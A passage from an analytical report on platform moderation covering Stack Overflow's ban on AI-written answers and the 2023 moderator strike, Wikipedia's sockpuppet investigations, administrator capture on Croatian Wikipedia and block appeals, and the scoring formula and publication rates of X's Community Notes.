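Deletion also distorts measurements of reversals. A user commenting on a chart in CRABOLO's *How often are closed questions re-opened?* (2014) pointed out that most closed questions are later deleted and so do not appear in the public data. Reopened questions therefore make up too large a share of those that remain, which makes appeals look more successful than they are.

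### AI-written answers and the moderators' strike

OpenAI announced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Five days later, Stack Overflow's moderators banned users from posting its output. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), the current text of the ban, gives the reasons. People were posting thousands of answers that looked plausible but were often wrong, and it took an expert reading closely to find the errors. The volume "effectively swamped" the volunteers who checked quality. Voting had worked partly because a convincing answer took some effort to write.

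The moderators decided to act against users instead of assessing each post. They could suspend someone they believed had used AI, even if the posts were otherwise acceptable. This reduced checking, but moderators now had to judge whether a person or an AI had written an answer. Votes don't help with that, because a reader who tests some code learns whether it works but not where it came from.

According to *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, the company told moderators in late May 2023 that they could no longer act on a post because it seemed AI-written, even if a detection tool had flagged it. The company told DevClass, a news site for developers, that the tools had "an alarmingly high rate of false positives" and that people who had posted original work had been suspended.

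Moderators and other contributors went on strike on 5 June. By 9 June their open letter had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of over 100 of the network's 538 elected moderators. One participant told IT Brew that spam was often staying up for half an hour or more. Wu and colleagues interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees and analysed 2,070 online messages. They found that AI had triggered the strike but that there had been resentment for years over the company's one-sided decisions, including its abrupt dismissal of a well-known moderator in 2019.

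### How strong was the evidence of wrongful suspensions?

The company published its case in June 2023 in *GPT on the platform*, which Philippe wrote on behalf of its community staff. The staff had run a detector on 500 answers written before ChatGPT existed, so every flag was a false positive. The detector flagged 18% of the answers at its middle setting and about 8% at a stricter one. Philippe considered 2% the highest rate at which the company could even begin to discuss using such a tool. But Stack Overflow moderators replied that they had not relied mainly on detectors, so the test is weak evidence of how often they were wrong.

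Philippe's other argument compared suspensions with the amount of AI-written text. Before the ban, moderators suspended about 0.4% of people within three weeks of their posting three or more answers in a week. Afterwards, they suspended 6.6%. If each person suspended after the ban had posted just three AI-written answers, the site would have received at least 330 such answers a week, but the company estimated only 70 to 100. Taken at face value, the figures imply that over two-thirds of these suspensions were mistaken.

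Two problems could have inflated this figure. The company estimated AI use from the drafts that its software saves while people type, because someone who pastes in a finished answer leaves few drafts. Someone who pasted AI text and then edited it at length could be mistaken for a person writing without AI. The comparison also sometimes matches suspensions to the wrong answers. If moderators suspended someone in May for AI-written answers from March, that person could still count among May's frequent answerers without having posted any AI text that month. Philippe acknowledged that measurement error or a change in users' behaviour could explain the gap, but thought the evidence for either was weak. Some suspensions were probably wrongful, but these figures cannot show how many.

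The sixteenfold rise in suspensions also doesn't prove that moderators were making mistakes. If many people had started pasting in AI answers, accurate enforcement would have produced a rise too. Philippe argued that losing nearly 7% of frequent answerers was unsustainable even if every suspension was correct. This is a reasonable worry about the site's survival, although the site may lose little by suspending people who only paste in AI answers.

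A more basic difficulty with the appeals was that in many of the AI cases, Philippe wrote, staff could neither confirm the accusation nor clear the user, whereas in other kinds of case they could almost always check what a moderator had done. Any reversal rate would therefore have depended on who had to prove their case. Few appeals would have succeeded if staff had upheld every suspension they could not disprove, but many would have if staff had required proof of AI use. When the daily script cancels votes, by contrast, the company has a record of those votes, and the user loses some points but can still post.

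The strike ended in August 2023 after negotiations. The company withdrew its restriction, let moderators enforce bans on AI-written posts again, and agreed to develop a test of how well they could recognise such posts.

*Unraveling the Impact*, a study of the ban, compared Stack Overflow with a programming forum on Reddit. It found that Stack Overflow's answers received more upvotes after the ban, which suggests that readers thought the answers had improved. Users also posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people contributed for the first time. With fewer answers to choose from, readers may have given more votes to each one, so the rise in upvotes may overstate the improvement.

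### The position in 2025 and 2026

At the end of July 2026 the ban still covered all AI-written posts, including answers that a person drafted and AI reworded. Penalties appear milder than in 2023, when the company let moderators suspend people for a first offence. According to Stack Overflow's help page *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, moderators will probably delete such posts, along with any reputation they earned. The author may receive a warning, or a suspension for repeated violations.

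The company has meanwhile introduced its own AI. AI Assist, a chatbot on Stack Overflow, draws on the site's answers and fills gaps with AI-written text, but does not add its replies to the answers that users vote on. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes a trial on other sites in the network whose moderators agreed to take part. An AI system drafts an answer, which stays hidden until community members have checked and edited it. That should keep many errors from readers, but volunteers still have to do the expert checking that overwhelmed them in 2022.

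There may be fewer volunteers to moderate Stack Overflow. Techzine reports that people asked 78% fewer questions on the site in December 2025 than a year earlier. A smaller site needs fewer moderators, but it also gives newcomers fewer chances to earn the reputation they need to replace moderators who leave.

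## Wikipedia: public records, sockpuppet cases and appeals

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles without registering. Wikipedia has no equivalent of Slashdot's karma or Stack Overflow's reputation points, so an editor who wants to know whether to trust another has to look at that person's past edits. The software keeps every version of every page, along with the time of each change and the account that made it.

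An editor who thinks a change is bad can undo it, and this "revert" appears in the page's history like any other edit. If the two editors still disagree, they should discuss it on the article's talk page. Larger disputes, such as whether to delete an article, go to a discussion that anyone can join and that an uninvolved editor closes. The closer should judge the arguments by Wikipedia's policies instead of counting votes. Ten people who write only "keep" can therefore lose to two who show that no independent source has covered the subject.

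Fake supporters are less useful under this rule than on a site that counts votes, but a closer may still hesitate to overrule ten apparently independent people on one side. Wikipedia also forbids canvassing. An editor may announce a discussion in neutral terms but may not seek out people who are likely to agree. Other editors can spot an invitation posted on Wikipedia, but not one sent in a private chat.

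The editors of each language edition elect administrators, who can delete pages and block accounts from editing. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026), a study of 284 language editions, reports that administrators take more than a million actions a year. Each edition writes most of its own rules, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts them all, seldom intervenes. The English edition had 411 active administrators in April 2026, a record low, according to *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026), an article in the volunteers' newspaper, The Signpost.

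A public log shows who blocked whom, when and for how long. Researchers can extract this automatically, as *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) did for 72,332 blocked users, whereas Stack Overflow's public data leave out who voted for whom. Raw block counts need careful interpretation. *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (2016) found that administrators had blocked 746,349 registered accounts at least once. That was 2.8% of all accounts, a share lowered by the many registered accounts that have never made an edit. Among editors who had taken part in debates about deleting articles, the share was 14.6%. Some editors also ask for a block to force themselves to take a break.

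### How editors investigate sockpuppets

A blocked editor can register again under another name within minutes, so the effectiveness of a block depends on how well the community can recognise the same person. Anyone who suspects that one person is misusing several accounts can open a case on Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page. The filer must link to specific edits that connect the accounts. For example, two accounts might have added the same unusual claim to an article with the same spelling mistake. Vague submissions are not pursued. The page advises that filers usually should not tell the accused about the case.

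An administrator, or a clerk who helps to run the process, then compares how the accounts behave. If this evidence is clear, a checkuser, one of a small group of trusted editors, can also examine private server records, such as the internet addresses from which an account connects. Checkusers will not run a check without behavioural evidence. This rule protects the privacy of honest editors, but someone who gives each account its own topics and style may never face a check.

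Technical evidence alone does not settle the case, because students at one university may share an address and one person can switch between a home connection and a phone. The checkuser therefore reports how likely it is that the accounts belong to the same person. An administrator weighs this with the behavioural evidence and either blocks the accounts or takes no action. If the suspect is an administrator, the evidence goes privately to the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of editors that rules on the most serious disputes.

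On 11 December 2025 the page listed 80 unclosed entries, the oldest filed on 13 August. In 35 of them, a checkuser had finished the technical check, but someone still had to interpret the results and decide the case. Simpler cases often closed on the day of filing. Human judgement seems to be the slow part, although administrators may have blocked some of the accounts before closing the case.

Wikipedia publishes no yearly total of investigations. The Arbitration Committee's *Arbitration Committee/Audit/Statistics* counts the checks each checkuser ran, and a case may need many checks or none. The December list includes 55 cases filed in the five days from 25 to 29 November, a pace of about 4,000 a year. This estimate is rough because the five days may have been unusual and the list may omit cases already archived.

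Since 4 November 2025, people who edit without logging in have appeared under a temporary account name instead of their internet address. Ordinary editors can no longer see whether two such edits came from the same address, so they have to rely more on behaviour or on colleagues with special access. The investigations page had to carry a warning against reporting accounts merely because they all had names in the new format.

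### Orangemoody: a paid network

In 2015 volunteer editors of English Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts that they suspected of secretly editing for pay and deleted 210 articles that the accounts had created, according to TechCentral.ie's *Wikipedia blocks 381 user accounts for dishonest editing* (2015). Most of the articles promoted businesses, business people or artists. Editors called the case Orangemoody after the first sockpuppet they identified. The journalist John Ribeiro reported that since June 2014 the rules had required paid editors to disclose their employer or client, so the secrecy broke the rules even where an article was accurate.

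Slate's *Wikipedia bans 318 accounts for doing clandestine brand promotion* (2015), whose headline apparently transposes two digits, describes the scheme. The group looked for people whose drafts or changes Wikipedia's editors had rejected, and offered to get the work onto the site for a fee. Its accounts first made small, acceptable edits to gain "autoconfirmed" status, which English Wikipedia grants automatically after four days and ten edits. Once a client had paid, the group asked for further monthly payments to maintain and defend the article, and sometimes threatened to delete it if the payments stopped.

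Wikipedia's openness helped both the group and the Foundation. Declined drafts are public, so the group could use them as a list of potential customers. The group's own edits were also public, and their similarity persuaded the Foundation that one coordinated group had made them. This kind of evidence can only expose accounts with similar edits, so any other accounts the group ran with a different writing style would not be among the 381.

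On average, each account had created little more than half an article. Losing one would have done the group little harm, so editors had to find most of the network to harm it seriously. Deleting the articles probably hurt the group more than blocking the accounts did, because clients were paying for the articles. A site that blocks a fake reviewer but leaves the reviews up doesn't impose this part of the penalty.

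### Croatian Wikipedia: collusion among administrators

Orangemoody's operators had no control over the people investigating them, but on Croatian Wikipedia the colluders were the administrators. *The Case of the Croatian Wikipedia*, a report the Wikimedia Foundation published in June 2021, concluded that a small group had controlled the edition between 2011 and 2020. The anonymous outside expert who wrote it thought its members were "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", as quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

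The group rewrote history to suit the Croatian far right. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) gives the example of Jasenovac, a Second World War camp run by the fascist Ustaše regime. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave known deniers' much lower death tolls as much weight as academic historians' figures.

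People detected the problem long before the group lost power. Editors had complained since about 2007 and newspapers had covered the story since 2010, according to *Croatian Wikipedia*, another Signpost article (Smallbones, 2021). In 2013 the complaints reached Meta-Wiki, where editors from all the language editions discuss shared business, but the group remained in power for another seven years.

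The group's members held the positions that could have been used to stop them. A founder of the Serbian edition, one of 15 people whom Kharazian and colleagues interviewed, said that the group's first leader was for a time practically the only active "bureaucrat", an editor who can appoint or remove administrators. A second leader coordinated decisions in private channels on Discord and Telegram. He installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, the editors who investigate suspected sockpuppets. One of these checkusers later fabricated technical data as part of a defence against accusations. An editor who suspected the group of using sockpuppets would have had to ask its allies to investigate.

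Kharazian and colleagues report that the group also commonly used sockpuppets to rig administrator elections. The Community Data Science Collective adds in its summary, *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture*, that the sockpuppets made the group's policies appear to have grassroots support. About 181 people edited Croatian Wikipedia in an average month, so even a few dozen fake voters could have made a large difference.

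Critics had few written rules to invoke. As late as June 2021, the edition's page on administrators described no procedure for removing one, and the edition had no agreed policy on blocking. One interviewee recalled an editor who pointed out the site's far-right bias and was blocked for hate speech. Another, who wrote about LGBT topics, said administrators repeatedly deleted the edits over technicalities of language and style. Many editors left, which further weakened the opposition.

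Outside help came slowly because discussions on Meta-Wiki could not reliably force a change on a local edition. The Foundation's report called this an "evident failure" and a significant weakness in how the whole movement governs itself. In November 2020, editors from across the Wikimedia projects agreed to ban the administrator Kubura, whom Smallbones identifies as the group's leader, from all of them. One participant said Kubura had commanded an "army of socks". Volunteers deserve most of the credit, since the Foundation did not begin its own investigation until three months after the ban. Its head of trust and safety admitted that the Foundation had not adequately understood the risks.

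The report partly blamed a 2003 decision to create separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions alongside the shared Serbo-Croatian one, because each national edition then attracted people with similar views. It recommended that the editions choose their administrators jointly and consider merging again. A larger and more varied electorate would be harder to capture. But Kharazian and colleagues point out that the Serbian and Bosnian editions came out of the same split but did not suffer the same takeover.

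### Why Serbian Wikipedia resisted, and the bans of 2026

Kharazian and colleagues think the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions avoided capture because they were less attractive targets. The Bosnian edition had a small audience, and the Serbo-Croatian edition had few readers and no national identity to appeal to. Serbian Wikipedia was as attractive a target as the Croatian edition, so they looked for an explanation in how the two were governed.

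In the Serbian edition's early years, its founder would make anyone who stayed and edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. The edition also had rules for removing administrators who abused their position. Voters needed an account at least three months old and a minimum number of recent edits, which made it harder to win elections with sockpuppets. One interviewee described the editors as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers. Kharazian and colleagues link this mix to earlier research in which politically mixed teams of editors wrote better articles than like-minded ones.

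Granting powers after a month may have worked because the founders quickly gathered a varied group before anyone thought the edition worth attacking. The policy still looks reckless, since a patient group of infiltrators could have taken over within a few months, and it might fail on an edition that already has millions of readers. The study cannot separate the effect of openness from the effects of formal rules or of the number of active editors, which averaged 318 a month on Serbian Wikipedia and 181 on the Croatian edition. The interviewees already knew the outcome when they explained it.

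Azerbaijani Wikipedia has drawn complaints similar to those about Croatian Wikipedia. Its editors said administrators misused blocks, ran sockpuppets and made decisions in WhatsApp and Facebook groups. A Meta-Wiki discussion ended in 2019 with the removal of one administrator. A steward, one of the elected volunteers with powers across all editions, acknowledged that the problems extended beyond that administrator.

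The Serbian edition's record became harder to interpret on 30 March 2026, when the Foundation banned at least six people from all Wikimedia projects who were among the edition's administrators and most active editors. Three other administrators then gave up their powers. The press mostly presented the bans as action against ultra-nationalists. In 2024 the Serbian magazine Vreme had reported biased articles on the Yugoslav Wars, and in 2025 another Serbian magazine, Radar, had reported biased articles on the country's anti-corruption protests. But an experienced Serbian editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six included both supporters and opponents of the government and did not appear to have acted together.

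The Foundation gave no public reasons, as is usual for its bans, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found collusion or acted on something else. If it did find evidence of a takeover, openness and formal rules protected the Serbian edition less well than Kharazian and colleagues believed. Secrecy may protect witnesses, but it leaves Wikipedians without the public record they use to check ordinary blocks. By April 2026 Serbian Wikipedia had about ten active administrators for 704,000 articles, and a group that small is easier for a few determined people to dominate.

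### Appealing a block

A blocked editor can normally still post on their own talk page, and appeals by adding a standard request there. According to Wikipedia's guide to appealing a block, other editors then review the person's edits and the reason for the block. Any uninvolved administrator can decide a clear-cut case. The administrator who imposed the block may comment. The process takes from hours to a few days, or more than a week if the case leads to a major discussion.

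Nobody publishes how many requests Wikipedia's main appeal process receives or how many succeed. The number of blocks would be a poor denominator. *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia's Volunteers*, a researcher's article in Techdirt, analyses all 20 million blocks English Wikipedia imposed in two decades. It reports a sharp recent rise, which came from administrators using bots to block proxies in advance. Proxies hide where a user is connecting from, and most of these blocks do not respond to anything a particular person has done.

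Such blocks can still catch innocent people. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) examined people who edited through Tor, a network that conceals its users' IP addresses. One complained in 2010 of being blocked while trying to post from a library. Another asked in Chinese in January 2008 what they had done wrong, and the study found no sign that anyone on English Wikipedia understood the question. A third wrote, in the site's own jargon, that Tor "should be soft blocked", and an administrator refused within 15 minutes.

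These are isolated examples, but they suggest that written appeals favour people who know the language and the rules. AI agents would have both advantages, since they can cite the relevant policy in fluent English. Reviewers would then lose one of the informal signs they may use to tell a serious appeal from a hopeless one.

Some appeals go to the Arbitration Committee, which considers them in private. It handles blocks that involve confidential evidence and sanctions that it imposed itself. Its page *Arbitration Committee/Appeals* gives quarterly figures, which add up as follows:

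| Year | Declined | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 181 | 29 | 14% |
| 2022 | 153 | 15 | 9% |
| 2023 | 184 | 18 | 9% |

The committee counts an appeal as accepted if it offers the editor a second chance or passes the case to the community, even if the original block was right, so the acceptance rate is not a reversal rate. Declined appeals include those that the editor withdrew and those outside the committee's remit, as well as those it found to have no merit. The figures leave out appeals that the committee dismissed without discussion, such as those made straight after a refusal.

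At least 30 appeals were open at the start of 2021, but the backlog soon shrank. From then until March 2024, the committee never had more than 14 left open at the end of a quarter, and it usually decided 40 to 60 per quarter. Panel review takes more time because several arbitrators consider each appeal. If eight arbitrators had each spent half an hour on every one of the 202 appeals decided in 2023, they would have spent about 800 hours in total, compared with the roughly nine hours that Server Fault's reviewers might have spent on closed questions in a year. In February 2024 the committee stopped routinely hearing appeals against checkusers' blocks, which had made up the overwhelming majority of its appeals. This reduced its workload, but blocked editors lost one way to have a panel review evidence they were not allowed to see.

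### Who gets a hearing

*Evaluating arbitration and conflict resolution mechanisms in the Spanish Wikipedia* (2014) suggests that status can affect who gets a hearing. In 2007 and 2008, the Spanish edition's arbitration committee dismissed 62 of the 69 cases that ordinary editors brought, but accepted 44% of those that administrators brought. Administrators may have prepared their cases better or known which ones were worth bringing. But an administrator was a party to 78% of all the disputes, so many of the dismissed cases were probably complaints about administrators.

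Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now one of its best-known critics, objects to permanent blocks that he considers petty or partisan. He argues that if one side in a conflict captures the ranks of administrators, it can systematically exclude the other. He believes this has happened to articles on the war in Gaza, and cites a study by the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism. The Croatian case shows that his general fear is reasonable. In the opinion of one steward interviewed by Kharazian and colleagues, English Wikipedia's established institutions make it hard to capture.

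The public log would allow a better test. Researchers could sample blocks from a disputed topic, remove anything that shows which side the editor was on, and ask people from both sides whether each block was fair. If they judged blocks against one side's editors to be much less fair than blocks against the other's, that would support Sanger. The test would miss editors who gave up before anyone blocked them, as many did on Croatian Wikipedia.

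Sanger also wants arbitrators to give their real names. DiResta reports in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Republican politicians have also demanded the names. Named arbitrators would find it harder to hide a conflict of interest but would be easier to intimidate. The Foundation did not name the author of its Croatian report, presumably to prevent harassment.

DiResta compares Wikipedia's appeals with those of Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's AI company launched in 2025. Grokipedia had 855,279 AI-written articles at launch, with no human editors or talk pages. Readers could only send suggestions to the chatbot. Its entry on DiResta falsely claimed that her team had censored 22 million tweets, and the correction took about two weeks. Some Wikipedia errors last longer, but the more important difference is that on Wikipedia she could have presented her evidence in public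 and appealed if an editor rejected it.

### Newcomers driven away by quality control

Most people never appeal. A newcomer whose first edit is reverted within a minute can leave, and there will be no record of whether the edit was good. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues studied this loss in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), after the number of active editors on English Wikipedia had grown rapidly until 2007 and then declined. They used newcomers' early edits to distinguish people who were trying to help from vandals, and tracked which of them stayed.

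The decline came from Wikipedia rejecting more work by well-meaning newcomers, not from a shortage of them. Newcomers whose work was rejected were less likely to continue. As the site grew, its editors had built bots and semi-automatic tools to remove vandalism quickly. Someone using one of these semi-automatic tools sees a stream of suspicious changes and can undo one with a click, without explaining what was wrong with it. The written rules had also become harder to change, especially for newer editors.

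These are correlations, and the rejected newcomers may have differed from the others in ways the study could not measure. The easiest articles had also been written by 2007, which would have left beginners with less to do. But the explanation fits the timing and gives a plausible mechanism. It also shows a weakness in how sites usually judge their filters, because a tool that removes vandalism in seconds looks successful on a count of bad edits, while the resulting shortage of experienced editors appears only years later. The number of administrators may have fallen partly because volunteers who might have stood for election had left after their first week.

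The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because a rejected agent does not feel discouraged, and its operator can tell it to try again. But operators do respond to costs. If an open directory wrongly filters out a good agent's first jobs, the small firm running it may withdraw it, while a spammer with thousands of accounts treats rejections as a routine expense. Strict filtering could then raise the proportion of spammers among those still applying.

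### AI-written text and automated editors

English Wikipedia banned most AI-written article text on 20 March 2026. The guideline prohibits editors from using large language models to generate or rewrite articles, on the grounds that such text often breaks the site's core content policies. It makes two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under separate rules.

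Bluerasberry and colleagues report that the proposal passed with overwhelming support after a discussion that began in December 2025. Supporters wanted to spare volunteers from cleaning up invented sources and other violations, and to protect editors from unfair accusations of using AI. These aims conflict, as they did on Stack Overflow, because volunteers enforcing a ban can misjudge whether AI wrote a text. Wikipedia has one advantage, which is that its articles should cite sources. A reference to a nonexistent book is stronger evidence of AI use than a suspicious style, and anyone can check it.

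The community has also resisted AI features from the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. In June 2025 the Foundation suspended a planned trial of AI-generated summaries at the top of articles after a backlash from editors.

Wikipedia has used bots for most of its history, and its older rule for them also applies to AI agents that edit by themselves. Operators must get approval before an automated account starts editing, and administrators can block an unapproved bot even if its edits are good. There is no published count of AI agents blocked for editing, and one would be hard to compile because an unapproved agent that writes well looks much like a person.

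That resemblance also threatens sockpuppet investigations. *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* lists manipulation that adapts at machine speed as a problem platforms did not face when people did the editing. Editors caught Orangemoody because its accounts behaved alike, and checkusers still need behavioural evidence before they look at technical data. One operator could now tell a hundred agents to write in different styles, at different hours and on different subjects. To catch them, investigators would have to look for a shared purpose, such as serving the same clients or supporting the same disputed claim, but honest editors who happen to agree can share a purpose too.

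## Community Notes: how a note is scored and how often it appears

Community Notes uses a formula to decide which notes to show, whereas on Wikipedia a person weighs the arguments and closes a dispute. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, other contributors rate the notes, and X shows a note to all its users only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X, then named Twitter, launched the programme in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted or tested similar systems.

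The first version displayed whichever note had the most helpful ratings. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors tended to rate notes from their own political side as helpful and notes from the other side as unhelpful. X therefore replaced the count with a bridging algorithm.

### From proposal to display

To join Community Notes, a person needs a verified phone number, a clean record and at least six months of activity on X. New contributors can only rate notes. They gain points when their ratings match the status a note eventually receives and lose points when they don't. Once they have five points, they can write notes. This screens out careless raters, but it also rewards newcomers for guessing what others will decide. Any user can request a note on a post, and if enough people do, X alerts its most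 successful note writers.

Raters call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. Every note starts with the status "needs more ratings". The software recalculates the scores every hour and may change the status to "helpful", which puts the note under the post, or to "not helpful". *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that a note that qualifies for display waits 30 to 60 minutes before it appears, and that its status can change for two weeks after its author submits it. X then locks the status.

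X publishes the scoring code. It also publishes the ratings after 48 hours, under identifiers that outsiders cannot link to X profiles. Researchers can therefore rerun the scoring, which they cannot do for Stack Overflow because its votes are secret.

### The formula

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a team that includes four members of X's Community Notes staff, set out the core model. It predicts the rating that each person will give each note:

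predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Leniency is a rater's general tendency to call notes helpful. The rater's and the note's viewpoints are positions on a single scale that runs through zero. The model multiplies the two positions, so the product is positive and the predicted rating is higher when they are on the same side of zero, and the predicted rating is lower when they are on opposite sides.

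The software uses only the record of who gave which rating, so raters don't have to declare their politics. It chooses values for all the terms at once to bring its predictions as close as possible to the real ratings. Two people who regularly disagree end up far apart on the scale, which reflects whatever division best explains the ratings and need not be left against right.

A note's helpfulness score is the approval that remains after the model accounts for lenient raters and shared viewpoints. The core model publishes a note only if this score reaches about 0.40, its viewpoint score lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some smaller tests.

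### Why a large one-sided crowd gains little

In a simplified model without the average and leniency terms, a note is scored by plotting its ratings against the raters' viewpoints and fitting a straight line through the points. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height where the rater's viewpoint is zero is the note's helpfulness.

Suppose ten raters are at −1 and ten are at +1. If everyone at −1 gives the note a 0 and everyone at +1 gives it a 1, the line rises from 0 to 1 and its height at the centre is 0.5. If both groups give the note a 1, the line is flat and its height at the centre is 1.

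If 1,000 more people at +1 rate the first note as helpful, its average rating rises from 0.5 to 0.99. But the line still runs from 0 on one side to 1 on the other, so its height at the centre stays at 0.5 and can rise only if the side at 0 rates the note higher.

The real model also subtracts the overall average, so these toy scores can't be compared directly with the 0.40 threshold. If that average were 0.5 and the raters were neither lenient nor harsh, the two notes would score 0 and 0.5, and X would publish only the second.

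When nobody on the other side has rated the note, many lines fit the ratings equally well. The real model selects one by penalising large values, with a penalty five times as heavy on helpfulness as on viewpoint. In the toy case, if a large crowd at +1 all give a note a 1, the model attributes about five-sixths of their support to viewpoint and one-sixth to helpfulness. A crowd can get the note a higher helpfulness score if some of its accounts first build up rating histories that place them on the other side.

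The penalty also holds back notes that few people have rated. Laprevotte calculates that it works like nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness:

helpfulness = r × k / (k + 8.97)

where k is the number of ratings and r is how far they exceed, on average, what the other terms predict. A note with nine ratings needs an r of about 0.80 to reach the threshold, while a note with 50 ratings needs only 0.47. This protects readers from notes that a few early raters happened to like. But Laprevotte found 178,783 unpublished notes that would have passed if they had kept receiving ratings of the same quality. Many had stopped receiving them. Among those at least six months old, 44% got no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

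### How many notes appear

Selvam and colleagues analysed 1.85 million notes in data to January 2025. X rated 7.9% of them helpful and 4.0% not helpful, while the other 88.1% still needed more ratings. Yet 60% of individual ratings were "helpful", so most hidden notes have neither won clear agreement nor been clearly rejected. The total includes notes arguing that a post needs no note. X does not display these, so the share rated helpful among notes meant for display is somewhat higher than 7.9%.

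Newer figures are similar. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, since updated with data to June 2026, report that 9.4% of notes written since January 2024 were rated helpful and 87.1% needed more ratings. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, report that the helpful share fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. In Laprevotte's data, X published 10.7% of the notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. This higher figure may reflect a partial recovery, or it may include notes that X later took down. Meta has published about 6% of the notes proposed on its platforms.

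Many hidden notes should presumably stay hidden, but some are accurate. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared. Agreement across the political divide is hardest to get on subjects like this.

Truong and colleagues used simulated honest raters to estimate how many good notes the core model misses. When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the model missed only 1.3% of the notes that deserved publication. When each rater saw a small fraction of the notes, as on X, the model missed more than 40% in every setup they tried. The exact rates depend on their assumptions about raters and notes, but the gap suggests that a shortage of ratings could keep many good notes from being published even when every rater is honest.

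### How late they appear

Estimates of the delay vary with the years covered and with when researchers start counting. Truong and colleagues give an average of 26 hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that posts waited an average of 65.7 hours for their first helpful note but a median of 15.3, since a few very late notes pull the average up. The median was 6.2 hours when counted from the note's submission. Much of the delay therefore seems to occur before anyone writes a note that will be rated helpful, and faster scoring cannot reduce that part.

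Posts usually spread faster than notes appear. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours from post to displayed note, while a post gets half its reposts in 6.25 hours on average. By that halfway point, according to research that Mohammadi and colleagues review, X has attached only 13.5% of the notes it will eventually display. Another study in their review found that a displayed note cuts reposts by nearly half, so late notes prevent many fewer reposts than they could have.

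Raters are also becoming scarcer relative to notes. Arora and colleagues found that contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while the number of ratings per note fell by 35%. X has accepted notes from AI writers since July 2025, which may explain part of the increase. Arora and colleagues propose reusing notes that have already been rated helpful when the same claim appears elsewhere. Of 340 claims with helpful notes on X, they found 140 on Bluesky, a rival network. But only 73% of the matches were correct when software searched for posts on its own, so automated reuse would save raters' time but put some notes on the wrong posts.

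### Whether writers stay

Writers are leaving sooner than they used to. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still contributing a year later, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. The figure fell to 34% for those who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% for the second half. New writers have so far more than replaced those who left, but the programme depends heavily on a few writers. The most productive 1% have written 36% of the helpful notes since 2024.

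Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether people give up because nobody sees their work. They compared newcomers whose first notes scored just above the publication threshold of 0.40 with those whose notes scored just below. Chance largely decides which notes appear when scores are that close to the threshold, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Mohammadi and colleagues quote an earlier result from this study, in which publication raised retention by 5%, but with the data to June 2026, it is unclear whether publication has any positive effect. Publishing more notes might help readers without making writers more likely to stay.

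### The second scoring model

On 10 November 2025 X added a second model, called the Gaussian scorer. It scores notes after the core model does, and can publish notes with fewer ratings. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, attributes the change to criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

The published share of 10.7% comes from the ten months after this launch, but the new model may not be the reason for it, because AI-written notes were also increasing at the time. The new model also has not replaced the older approach. The core model and three variants of it decided 89.4% of the published notes that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues examined.

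### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a different way to publish notes before they have gathered many ratings. X would compare the support for a new note with the support that earlier notes had when X published them. If the new note has at least as much support as five of those earlier notes, it can appear.

The comparison uses four measurements from each side of the viewpoint scale:

- the strength of support, adjusted for how lenient each rater usually is;
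- the strength of opposition, adjusted in the same way;
- the number of ratings;
- the number of ratings from people far from the centre.

A new note must equal or beat a precedent on all eight measurements, so extra support on one side cannot make up for a lack of it on the other. The precedent can be on any subject, so a note about vaccines can rely on one about football. The rule also requires support worth about eight typical ratings. It rejects a note if X has ever rated another note "not helpful" that did at least as well on every measurement. The new note must also still qualify after the software adds one imaginary opposing rating of the greatest possible weight.

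Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. X had published 91,670 of them. The rule would have published 105,019, including 69,074 that X also published, and it would have published these shared notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did. If X published every note selected by either method, it would publish 39% more notes than it does now.

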